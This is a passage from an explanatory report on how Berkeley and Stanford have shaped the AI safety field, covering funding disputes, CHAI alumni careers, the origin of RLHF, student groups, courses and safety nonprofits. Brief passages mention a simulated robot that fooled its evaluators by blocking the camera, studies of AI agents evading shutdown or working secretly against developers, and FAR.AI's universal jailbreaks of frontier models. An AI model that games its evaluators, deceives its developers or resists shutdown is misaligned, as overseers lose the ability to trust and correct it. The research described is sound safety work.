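Researchers from both universities have helped write the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in England. The report is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and covers loss of control among other risks. Newman and Bommasani were among the writers of the first full edition, in January 2025, and its senior advisers included Stuart Russell and Song from Berkeley and Liang from Stanford. Nestor Maslej of Stanford, who managed HAI's annual AI Index and worked on the transparency index, helped write an update in October 2025. The organizers treated people from both universities as authorities on AI risk, including some who mostly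 research other harms. Dozens of people worked on these documents, though, so being listed doesn't show how much anyone shaped the conclusions.

### Does company money shape HAI's agenda?

Critics say HAI is too close to the companies it studies. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* examined 22 academics whom Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley, invited to a private discussion of AI in February 2024. Khanna had promised objective experts, but the Project counted 15 with ties to large technology companies. The 15 included Li, formerly Google Cloud's chief scientist for AI, and three other Stanford professors connected with HAI, which the Project describes as backed by Google and Microsoft.

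Some of the ties were weak. The group counted a dean who had been a visiting researcher at Microsoft eight years earlier, and it acknowledged that some of the academics had criticized the industry. But the concern about funding predates this dispute. In *Silicon Hill Big Tech Big Checks*, a column in a Stanford student publication, Frank (2020) doubted that ethics research could be impartial if Google paid for it.

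Rob Reich, one of the Stanford professors on the list, replied by pointing to HAI's rules on donations. Under Stanford HAI's *Fundraising Policy*, donors cannot choose researchers' topics or block publication, and HAI discloses all corporate donations. However, a donor may restrict a gift to an area of research or even a specific project, so a company can choose to fund only subjects it likes.

HAI's industry programs secured $22 million in 2024–25, according to its annual report, though some of that may be for later years, so it isn't clear what share of the institute's income comes from companies. Its program for corporate members funded more than 50 new projects by over 40 professors, on uses of AI in areas such as financial technology, insurance and marketing. These are reasonable subjects, but also ones that companies would be expected to pay for.

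The transparency index is evidence that HAI's researchers can still criticize its backers. Google scored only 41 in 2025. IBM got the highest score in the index's history and disclosed six things that no other company did. Its membership in one of HAI's corporate programs might make the score look suspicious, but anyone can read its report. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper discloses this and states that the scores were final by then, that he had no further part in the project, and that Bommasani reviewed his contributions.

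Company money explains at most part of HAI's limited work on loss of control. Several companies that build the most powerful models warn about that danger themselves, and many of HAI's professors were established in other subjects before they joined. The money probably has more effect on which new projects get started. A professor with an idea about AI in insurance can seek support from a company-funded program. One who wants to study loss of control would probably have to find an outside donor or compete for HAI's own research grants, which totaled $5.7 million in 2025 across all subjects and seven schools.

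## Where doctoral students and postdocs went

Most of the researchers a university contributes to a field are students and postdocs who leave. Of the groups on either campus, CHAI has the fullest public record of where these people went. In September 2026 the center's web page listed 22 alumni, of whom 15 had been doctoral students, three postdocs, two research engineers, one an undergraduate and one the director of partnerships.

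The list leaves out at least one graduate. Scott Emmons, now at Google DeepMind, appears among the center's affiliates instead. Adding him gives 16 former doctoral students:

| Former student | Years at Berkeley | Employer | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | FAR.AI (founder) | Alignment and robustness |
| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | FAR.AI | Building the research community |
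| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Center for AI Safety (director) | AI risk |
| Daniel Filan | Not given | MATS | Training alignment researchers |
| Lawrence Chan | Not given | METR | Testing language models |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Google DeepMind | Safety of very capable AI |
| Scott Emmons | Not given | Google DeepMind | Alignment |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Google DeepMind | Training environments for AI agents |
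| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | OpenAI | Model safety |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Meta | Effects of social media rankings |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | MIT (professor) | Alignment |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013–2018 | Princeton (professor) | Safe robots |
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Stanford (professor) | Safe human–robot interaction |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Cruise | Self-driving cars |
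| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Hortus AI (chief executive) | Ethics and politics of machine learning |

MATS pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Of the 16, six went to company labs, five went to safety nonprofits and three became professors.

Nine of them clearly work on AI safety: Gleave, Gates, Hendrycks, Filan, Chan, Shah, Emmons, Toyer and Hadfield-Menell. Judging by their titles, Gates and Filan mostly support other people's research. The total is 11 if AI safety includes Fisac's and Sadigh's work on robots that must not hurt the people around them. Watkins may also count, but CHAI gives only her job title.

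At least eight of the 16 work for Bay Area employers: Sadigh, the two at OpenAI and all five at nonprofits. Hadfield-Menell, Fisac and Milli went to the East Coast. The other five, three of them at Google DeepMind, are harder to locate. An employer's address is only a rough guide to where someone lives; Russell's executive assistant, for example, lives in San Diego.

Parts of the list are years old. CHAI still describes Hadfield-Menell's 2021 move to MIT as upcoming and doesn't make clear whether Filan and Chan finished their doctorates. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, so Kurutach has probably left Cruise. The biggest gap is recent graduates, because some students on CHAI's current list have probably finished, and including them could change these proportions considerably.

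### Had they already chosen AI safety?

At least five of the 16 started their doctorates before CHAI opened in 2016. Shah is the clearest example of a student who changed subjects. He came to Berkeley in 2014 to work on program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a description of what it should do. He joined CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. The center gave him advisors and a place to work on the problem, though it doesn't seem to have been what convinced him. Without it, he might have had to finish a thesis on program synthesis before switching.

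Hadfield-Menell also turned toward safety while at Berkeley. He had come from MIT, where the robotics researchers Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez advised his master's work. Dennis had worked in theoretical computer science before joining the center.

Filan seems to have decided to work on AI safety before he arrived. In 2016 he worked with Marcus Hutter and others on whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own goals to make them easier to achieve. They concluded that it would leave its goals alone only if it foresaw the effects of changing them and judged those effects by its current goals. Steven Wang, one of the two engineers, studied at Berkeley and did research with Dragan, but he credits his interest in AI safety to a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers.

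Hadfield-Menell and Shah were among the two or three people, out of 16, who changed subject. Hadfield-Menell was the first author of the papers on assistance games and the off switch, and Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of new research, while at CHAI. If Berkeley made the difference for these two, its effect on them could easily matter more than its effect on everyone who arrived already committed.

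### The postdocs

All three postdocs on the alumni list came to CHAI with doctorates from other universities. Karthika Mohan studied causal inference at UCLA under Judea Pearl, spent 2017 to 2021 at Berkeley, and then became an assistant professor at Oregon State University. Erdem Bıyık wrote his Stanford thesis under Sadigh, worked with Russell and Dragan in 2022 and 2023, and then joined the faculty of the University of Southern California.

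Alex Turner took his doctorate at Oregon State and interned at CHAI during it. He proposed that an AI should finish its task while changing its ability to do other tasks as little as possible. This is one answer to the problem of a cleaning robot that breaks a vase, since it doesn't require a list of everything the robot mustn't break. After a year as a postdoc, he went to Google DeepMind and later resigned.

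Two of the three postdocs became professors, compared with three of the 16 doctoral students. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because people who want a company job have little reason to take a postdoc first. The center's influence on postdocs is harder to see because Mohan and Bıyık already had their specialties, and Bıyık's was close to the center's subject.

### Christiano, Schulman and Bowman

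CHAI's list leaves out some of the most influential people, including Paul Christiano. After a mathematics degree at MIT, he did his doctorate under Umesh Vazirani in Berkeley's theoretical computer science group. His 2017 thesis, *Manipulation-Resistant Online Learning*, is about how a system that learns from many users can still serve the honest ones when others feed it misleading data. He was already working on alignment by then, and had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016.

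Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and led its language model alignment team. In 2021 he left to work on more theoretical questions and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The US government hired him in 2024 as head of safety at its new AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Citing anonymous sources, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff threatened to resign over the appointment because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good.

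In August 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. A month later he joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He was still an advisor at NIST, where he was to stay out of matters involving OpenAI. He changed roles so often that a count like the one above would have listed him under a different kind of employer almost every time.

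John Schulman, Abbeel's student, helped found OpenAI in 2015 before finishing his doctorate. He moved to Anthropic in 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment, but left after about six months and became chief scientist at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. He contributed to safety mainly through general-purpose learning algorithms, which he developed for other reasons.

Stanford's best-known example is Sam Bowman, whose 2016 dissertation, *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations*, is about how neural networks represent the meaning of sentences. He became a professor at New York University and later worked on alignment at Anthropic. Like Schulman, he moved into safety after a doctorate on a different subject.

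Stanford has also trained several of Berkeley's safety researchers, including Steinhardt and Abbeel as well as Russell and Plaut. Sadigh went the other way.

### Learning from human preferences

The idea that traveled furthest with these alumni is the one behind RLHF, which Christiano and his colleagues published in 2017. They wanted to train a program on tasks where nobody could write down a good reward. Their method repeats three steps:

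1. The program acts, and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches two clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call it a tie or decline to choose.
3. A second neural network, which predicts the reward, adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

The third step needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the method takes the probability that a person prefers the first clip to be

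e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the probability is about 73%. If people keep choosing the second clip, training lowers the first total and raises the second. Christiano and his colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability to 71%. This matters most when one clip is plainly better, because a single careless answer could otherwise distort the rewards.

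They tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. These already had rewards, but the researchers hid them from the program and used them only to measure its progress. Contractors compared the clips after reading one or two sentences about each task. They took three to five seconds per answer, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

With 700 comparisons, the program did nearly as well on the robot tasks as one trained on the real reward. The Atari games were harder, though with 5,500 human comparisons the program learned a good deal on most of them. It never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human comparisons worked better than the game's own score. The contractors rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, while the score counted only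 completed passes.

In the most striking result, the researchers used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The task had no existing reward to compare with. They could easily recognize a backflip, but writing a formula for a good one would have been very hard.

OpenAI described an early failure in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The person evaluating the robot had rewarded what the video clip showed. Emmons later studied the same weakness in language models.

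Several parts of the method came from Berkeley. The simulated robots learned with trust region policy optimization, an algorithm Schulman had developed there with Abbeel, Sergey Levine and others. The broader aim of learning a reward from people goes back to Ng and Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning normally requires someone to demonstrate the task, which people can't do for some tasks, such as a one-legged robot's backflip.

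The central idea of using comparisons came from outside Berkeley. Riad Akrour and colleagues in France had trained programs on people's preferences several years earlier, and the probability rule is a version of one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In 2017, Sadigh and Dragan were also using comparisons at Berkeley to learn how people wanted a car to drive. Sadigh continued this research at Stanford, where Bıyık joined her. Christiano's team made the approach work with large neural networks and with few enough answers that a company could afford it. A Berkeley education had prepared two of the people this work depended on.

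OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In "Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano and Schulman, found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The team used a newer algorithm that Schulman had developed at OpenAI.

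The main complaint against the work stems from this success. A method that makes chatbots pleasant and useful helps companies sell them, which brings in more money for building stronger ones. Christiano has defended the research by arguing that companies would soon have found other ways to make chatbots useful, and that alignment researchers needed to get simple methods working before they could study harder problems. The first point is plausible, since fine-tuning on good examples also helps a lot. It is harder to judge how much time the method saved the companies, and even a few months could matter if safety research is behind.

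### Who leads safety at the frontier labs

Several people usually share responsibility for safety at a frontier lab, and they change jobs often. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff in 2026 that he was leaving. Saachi Jain took over temporarily, and the safety teams were to report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. OpenAI had also hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

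Anthropic's leaders are harder to identify. Kiến Thức's *Hai kỹ sư Google DeepMind nghỉ việc để cảnh báo AI*, a Vietnamese news article, describes Evan Hubinger as a leader of alignment science at Anthropic. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences, joined the company in 2024 to lead alignment research.

| Company | Person | Role | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mia Glaese | Vice president of research and safety | Unclear |
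| OpenAI | Saachi Jain | Interim head of safety systems | Stanford, then a doctorate at MIT |
| OpenAI | Dylan Scandinaro | Head of preparedness | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Evan Hubinger | Leader in alignment science | Harvey Mudd College, no doctorate |
| Anthropic | Jan Leike | Joined to lead alignment research | Doctorate at the Australian National University |
| Google DeepMind | Anca Dragan | Director of AI safety and alignment | Jacobs University Bremen, then a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon |

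None of the four people whose education is clear has a doctorate from Berkeley or Stanford. Berkeley's strongest link is Dragan, who trained elsewhere and joined Berkeley as a professor. If the table went one level further down, it would add Shah's doctorate from Berkeley and Bowman's from Stanford. Either way, neither university dominates the leadership of these teams the way Berkeley dominates the list of nonprofits that CHAI's alumni joined.

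Hubinger's case also shows that a doctorate isn't essential. Neel Nanda, who had a mathematics degree from Cambridge and no doctorate, worked with Filan on the inner structure of neural networks as a CHAI intern and later led a Google DeepMind team on that subject. A count of degrees wouldn't include any effect CHAI had on his career. Six people are too few to describe the whole field, and nobody appears to have published a large dataset on where AI safety researchers studied.

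### Pay, access to models and future professors

Companies can pay far more than universities. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 a year plus equity for the preparedness job that Scandinaro later took. CHAI's internships in Berkeley pay the equivalent of $60,000 a year. The gap is usually smaller, since this compares a senior executive with a beginner.

Not every researcher takes the highest-paying job. Josh Engels, an MIT graduate, left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in 2026 and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI to join METR. Raj reports in *Google DeepMind researcher quits, says AI may cause 'immense harm'* that Engels had enjoyed the job but thought the stakes were too high. Five of CHAI's 16 former students also chose nonprofits, although some could probably have earned more at a company.

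Access to models may matter as much as pay. A student on campus can study open models or pay to send questions to closed ones. Neither lets the student see how a company trained its best model, and someone would need to see that to check whether the training had rewarded deception.

Outsiders are starting to get this kind of access, but so far not through universities. OpenAI admitted Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to work secretly against their developers.

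The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four groups but objects that the arrangement doesn't give them the employee-level access Sam Altman promised. For instance, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Even so, these groups now offer researchers a better chance to study how frontier models develop than a doctoral program does. Berkeley has some indirect access through Chan, who works at METR, and Steinhardt, who helped found Transluce.

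Universities have gained fewer professors from CHAI's recent alumni than from its earlier ones. CHAI's three alumni professors finished their doctorates in 2017, 2018 and 2020. None of the nine alumni whom CHAI lists as leaving between 2021 and 2024 is a professor, counting Kurutach by his 2021 graduation. Some may still become professors, and Mohan and Bıyık did find faculty jobs in those years. But the change is consistent with companies hiring rapidly and the most advanced models moving out of universities' reach during that period.

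When a graduate becomes a professor elsewhere, the Bay Area also loses that professor's future students. If Hadfield-Menell graduates one student every two years for 30 years, he will have trained 15 researchers, almost as many as are in the table. Some may move to the Bay Area, as Julian Yocum did when he started a doctorate at Berkeley in 2024 after working with Hadfield-Menell as a master's student at MIT.

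People at companies and nonprofits can teach too. Owain Evans, who leads a research group in Berkeley, mentors newcomers through MATS, where Filan is a research manager. Programs like MATS can take more people than a professor can, and they don't depend on university openings. But they usually last months, while a doctoral student has five or six years to learn how to choose a problem and stay with it.

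## Student groups and courses on the two campuses

Many people first come across AI safety as undergraduates, in a club or a course, years before they could become doctoral students. At Stanford, much of the student activity on AI safety grew out of a course on human extinction.

Stanford's THINK 65, "Preventing Human Extinction," covers uncontrollable AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Steve Luby, an epidemiologist, had the idea for the course. He wrote to Paul Edwards, a historian of computing and climate science whom Stanford had just hired, and invited him to co-teach it. Edwards had never met Luby but agreed at once. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), they first taught the course in spring 2019, and about 100 students took it the next year.

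Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for the two professors to add student research and a speaker series. The professors launched the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) in May 2020. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* (2021) records another $1.5 million over two years for student fellowships, career development and faculty support.

Stanford EA, the campus effective altruism club, says on its *Meet the Team* page that Kuhan Jeyapragasan and other members founded SERI. Jeyapragasan was the club's president in 2020 and helped design the summer program. But Luby and Edwards were already teaching their course when the club and Open Philanthropy contacted Luby, so the professors and the students probably both deserve credit.

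In its first summer, SERI planned to pay undergraduates $7,500 each for 10 to 20 research projects. Applicants had to find a mentor and write a proposal. Scores applied, most often with ideas about climate change, but also about nuclear policy and bioengineering. The program therefore attracted many students who worried about catastrophes but had not decided to focus on AI. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists another $210,000 for summer stipends in March 2021, enough for 28 students at the 2020 rate. SERI also ran an introductory reading group on AI safety, and Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* mentions a student project that forecast how quickly AI might take off.

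MATS began under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which now seems to be mainly a forum for academic research and conferences. The menu on SERI's *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* lists a conference or symposium for every year from 2023 to 2026, but summer fellowships only for 2020 and 2021. In-person registration for the April 2026 symposium filled up, according to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026).

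### Stanford AI Alignment

Stanford AI Alignment, or SAIA, split off from the effective altruism club in spring 2022. The club had noticed that talks on alignment attracted many students its organizers had never met. Meanwhile, some existing members felt that the club had become all about AI. Mukobi, in *The Tree of Life*, set out a plan for the new group that would take a student from a first meeting to a job:

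1. Organizers email student mailing lists and offer free food and books at an hour-long introductory session.
2. Students who want to know more join a reading group on technical alignment or AI governance.
3. Organizers invite the most promising graduates of the reading groups to become core members, who get individual mentoring, work together every week and start doing research.
4. The group helps core members find jobs, and some of them come back as mentors.

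Gabriel Mukobi, then an undergraduate, calculated that an organizer working 10 hours a week could run two reading groups of eight and support five core members. Four organizers could handle 64 readers and 20 core members, a ratio of 31%. A smaller share of readers could become core members, because reading groups turn over every term while core members stay. If each core member stayed for three terms, the group would have room for only about seven new ones each term, or roughly one in ten readers.

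These numbers were a plan, and Mukobi added in June 2023 that the group had diverged significantly from parts of it. The best figure for actual participation comes from Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post, who reported that 100 students had completed SAIA's introductory and intermediate discussions by July 2023. Anchorage Daily News reprinted her article as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). It is unclear what share of these students became core members or took safety jobs.

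Mukobi wanted to judge SAIA mainly by the number of students who moved into alignment and would not have done so without the group. This is as hard for a club to measure as it is for a university. He argued that many talented students had never heard of alignment and would otherwise go into finance, technology or consulting.

SERI sponsored the group, and Open Philanthropy helped support dozens of similar clubs at other universities. SAIA's own budget is unclear.

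### The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students

Berkeley's student group, BASIS, was active by spring 2023. Good Ventures lists a $227,000 grant to the university for the group's education, research and policy work. On its profile, under the name Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative, the group advertises a research program and a DeCal, Berkeley's term for a student-taught course.

BASIS offers a similar progression from reading to research. Its policy fellowship is for newcomers. The draft syllabus that BASIS adapted from Harvard's student group starts with the difference between AI safety and AI security, then assigns a video on what a neural network is. Students who want to do research can apply to work with a supervisor, and BASIS's *Fall 2024 Projects* (2024) lists five projects.

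The group also introduces members to employers. *Andon Labs x BASIS*, by Andon Labs and BASIS, records 132 attendees at an event to recruit technical interns. Andon Labs is a startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, including a vending machine at Anthropic's office and a café in Stockholm. Attendance is a poor measure of how many people got jobs, and some of the 132 may never have joined a BASIS reading group.

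Andon Labs also shows why "a job in AI safety" can be hard to define. Its tests have revealed signs of misalignment in recent models, but it also develops businesses that need no people to run them. Mukobi similarly worried that SAIA, by teaching machine learning, might produce people who make AI more capable, so he wanted to select students who were reasonably altruistic and cared about safety.

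### SPAR

Students who finish an introductory reading group may want to try research, but experienced supervisors are scarce and student organizers have little time. BASIS started the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) in spring 2023 to address this problem. BASIS took the name and many of the materials from a program at Stanford AI Alignment.

According to *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* (2023), the program's first round had 12 supervisors and 38 participants from Berkeley and elsewhere. Three supervisors, Erdem Bıyık, Vivek Myers and Erik Jenner, were at Berkeley or CHAI. Others worked at Anthropic, Redwood Research and FAR AI or took part in MATS. One project studied whether AI agents evade shutdown after learning to allow it. In another, Marius Hobbhahn's team practiced finding hidden flaws in small models.

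The organizers accepted graduate students and MATS participants as supervisors because they thought someone could guide undergraduates well without being a famous researcher. They also recruited across universities so that supervisors could be selective, since a single campus might have only two students suited to a particular project.

Student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford ran the next round of SPAR together, as *SPAR seeks advisors and students for AI safety projects* describes. The program later outgrew the student groups, and *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR* (2024) announced that Kairos, a new organization that helps people enter AI safety, would run it from spring 2025.

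| Round | Projects | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 11 | 38 |
| Autumn 2023, first wave | 18 | Unclear |
| Spring 2025 | 46 | More than 160 |
| Spring 2026 | 137 | Unclear |

Both rounds with known attendance had about 3.5 participants per project. At that rate, the 137 projects listed in SPAR (2026) would have room for about 480 people. *SPAR Spring 2026* calls this the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship so far. Participants work part-time and remotely for three months, and their subjects now include governance, security and biosecurity as well as alignment.

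SPAR no longer depends on either campus, though Berkeley researchers still take part. In spring 2026, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun offered a project on detecting signs of deception or power-seeking in a model's internal activity and stopping the model before it acts. SPAR also helps participants move from research into jobs. *Attend SPAR's virtual demo day* (2025) advertised a career fair with METR, MATS, Goodfire and other safety organizations.

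### Courses for credit

A course can reach students who would never join a club, and it puts the subject under a university's ordinary rules for teaching and grading. Both universities have offered several:

| University | Course | Year | Teachers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | THINK 65 | From 2019 | Luby and Edwards | Human extinction, including from AI |
| Stanford | Student-led seminar | 2022 | SAIA organizers | AI alignment |
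| Stanford | CS 120 | 2024 and 2025 | Max Lamparth | Introduction to AI safety |
| Stanford | CS 283 | Unclear | Nate Persily, Rob Reich, Anka Reuel and Sanmi Koyejo | AI governance |
| Berkeley | Seminar | 2018 | Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch | Safety of advanced AI |
| Berkeley | DeCal | Unclear | BASIS members | AI safety |
| Berkeley | Song's course | Unclear | Dawn Song | Language models and safety |

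The list leaves out a seminar that Dorsa Sadigh led at Stanford because it is unclear whether students got credit for it. Open Philanthropy recommended $6,500 for visiting experts' travel, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University*.

At Stanford, students taught alignment for credit before the computer science department offered its own course. Edwards told Tiku in 2023 that a new postdoc would soon teach "a regular Stanford class" on alignment, not led by students or outside experts. That class was probably CS 120, which Lamparth created as a postdoc.

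The syllabus for Stanford's CS 120 (Stanford University, 2025) mostly covers technical problems in current systems. Early lectures cover reward functions, human preferences and the effects of training data. Later ones cover jailbreaks, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), formal methods and evaluation. The main lecture on supervising more advanced AI comes near the end. Another lecture, on what intelligence is and whether it wants anything, was an ordinary class in 2024, but in 2025 students could skip it and watch a recording.

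Students in CS 120 read research papers, take weekly quizzes, review two classmates' projects and complete a final project of their own, worth a third of the grade. The project can be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations. A student who doubts that AI will ever threaten human survival could still do well in the course. The 2025 guests included Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, two speakers from OpenAI on mental health, and Deb Raji of Berkeley, who studies how to hold AI systems accountable.

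The governance course that Persily, Reich and colleagues teach is cross-listed in law, computer science, communication and political science, so it probably attracts future lawyers and officials who would not take a technical class.

Enrollment in CS 120 is unclear, though the course page asks auditors to contact Lamparth first so that the class does not outgrow its room, which suggests healthy interest. The universities' main machine learning courses, CS 229 at Stanford and CS 189 at Berkeley, are lecture courses that draw hundreds of students. THINK 65 had 100 students in 2020, and only a quarter of its subject matter was AI. One lecture on safety in CS 229 or CS 189 might reach more future engineers than a whole term of a specialized class, although they would learn far less about safety.

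### Do donors pay students to adopt a worldview?

Tiku's article is the best-known criticism of the student groups. She reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars to bring talent into AI safety. Its university fellowship paid undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for their group's expenses.

Critics worry about the money partly because of the ideas that may come with it. Students received free books by writers connected with effective altruism, and chances to travel and meet influential people. Some critics told Tiku that the movement's claims sounded more like religion than research. When Mukobi advertised SAIA's for-credit seminar in September 2022, he warned of possible human extinction but did not mention effective altruism or longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant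 future.

Mukobi argued for keeping the two apart because he thought people could do good alignment work without accepting effective altruism, and that the association put some of them off. His argument was reasonable, since a student can study reward hacking without holding any view about people in the distant future. But newcomers might want to know who funds a group and what its organizers believe, and the group could tell them without requiring them to agree.

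Another complaint is that the groups bypass academic criticism. Edwards made this point even though he co-directed SERI. He noticed that writers on the movement's online forums revised their work in response to comments, much as academics do after peer review, but without the same vetting by experts. He called this "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out."

SAIA's founding plan gives some support to this complaint. Mukobi wrote that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect its reputation. Skeptical professors are the people best placed to find mistakes in what the group teaches, though a young group may have good reason to avoid conflict with faculty. CS 120 partly fixes the problem, since its students read mainly published computer science papers.

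Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's team on ethical AI, objected that extinction had "hijacked" the conversation and drawn attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that both kinds of harm come from AI systems that do not behave as their programmers intended. This is only partly convincing, because an algorithm can do exactly what a lender intended and still treat people unfairly. Levine argued more convincingly that donors had a reason to fund work on speculative risks because few others would, and he pointed to Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics before the coronavirus.

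Mukobi told Tiku he understood why some people found the movement cultish. SAIA stopped giving away Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* after an old racist message by Bostrom became public, though Mukobi regarded this as Bostrom's failure, not the movement's. Luby said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have real concerns about AI. Edwards still considered climate change the greater threat, but ChatGPT and the rapid release of new models convinced him that universities should make room for AI safety.

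The argument about donors has since spread beyond campuses. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors. This charge is much broader than Tiku's. Large grants to student groups show that donors wanted more people to work on AI risk, but not that donors caused the public's distrust.

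### What participants did later

To judge whether the groups mainly recruited people to a worldview, one would want to know how many students changed their minds because of them. The effective altruism club clearly influenced Mukobi, for example, but it was only part of the reason his views changed. As a sophomore, he cared mostly about animal welfare and found it hard to believe that AI could cause human extinction. He then joined the club, and by 2022 rapid progress in AI had also made the warnings seem more plausible to him.

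Other students arrive already interested. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, describes students who attended summer camps with links to effective altruism in high school and then joined clubs in college. These students may have been persuaded before they reached campus, in which case a university group mostly gives them skills and contacts.

Little public information exists about members' later careers. Stanford's effective altruism club names only two alumni on its page, and the remaining entries are placeholders that read "Alumni Name." Jeyapragasan set up AI safety programs at MIT and Harvard but now works on strengthening democracy at Civitech. Felipe Calero Forero, who graduated in computer science in 2023, researched AI policy at GovAI and the RAND Corporation. At Berkeley, Aditya Mehta, who helped build the BASIS community, won a place in an AI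 governance research fellowship, according to ERA Fellowship's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* (2026).

Examples like these can't show how often the groups succeed, because organizations advertise the people who stayed in the field. The 38 participants in SPAR's first round would be a good place to start a count. More than three years have passed, so most of the undergraduates among them have probably graduated, and the group is small enough for the organizers to ask everyone where they work now and what they had planned to do before they joined.

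## Safety organizations founded by former students and faculty

SPAR outgrew the student groups that started it, and several larger safety organizations also began with people or programs from the two universities. The founders with strong ties in this table were studying or working at a university around the time they started their organizations.

| Organization | Founders | Campus tie | Year and place | Staff and budget | Present work |
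|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang | Strong: Hendrycks finished his Berkeley doctorate that year | 2022, San Francisco | Unclear | Research, advocacy, support for other researchers |
| FAR.AI | Adam Gleave | Strong: he was still a doctoral student at CHAI | 2022, Berkeley | Unclear | Research, tests of companies' safeguards, conferences |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Paul Christiano | Moderate: Berkeley doctorate, then four years at OpenAI | 2021, Berkeley | Unclear | Theoretical alignment research |
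| METR | Beth Barnes | Weak: it grew out of ARC | 2023, Berkeley | Unclear | Tests of what AI models can and might do |
| MATS | Ryan Kidd and others | Moderate: it began as a program of Stanford's SERI | 2021, now Berkeley and London | Unclear | Training for new researchers |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | Andrew Critch | Strong: Berkeley doctorate and a part-time post at CHAI | 2017, California | Two full-time core staff in 2023 | Services for university research groups |
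| Transluce | Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann | Strong: Steinhardt is a Berkeley professor | 2024, San Francisco | Sought $11 million in one year | Tools for studying AI models |

All four strong ties are to Berkeley, though Steinhardt earned his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang, according to his profile (*Jacob Steinhardt*) from SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI.

CAIS is best known for its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and its political arm sponsored SB 1047. CAIS also runs a computing cluster for AI safety researchers and an online course on machine learning safety, and has offered a fellowship for philosophy professors.

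FAR.AI does research and brings researchers together. Gleave (2025) reports in *AI in 2025* that his team found universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of dangerous requests, for Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 within a week or two of testing. More than 300 people attended FAR.AI's alignment workshop in San Diego in December 2025, just before one of the main machine learning conferences.

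### BERI, an outside employer for university groups
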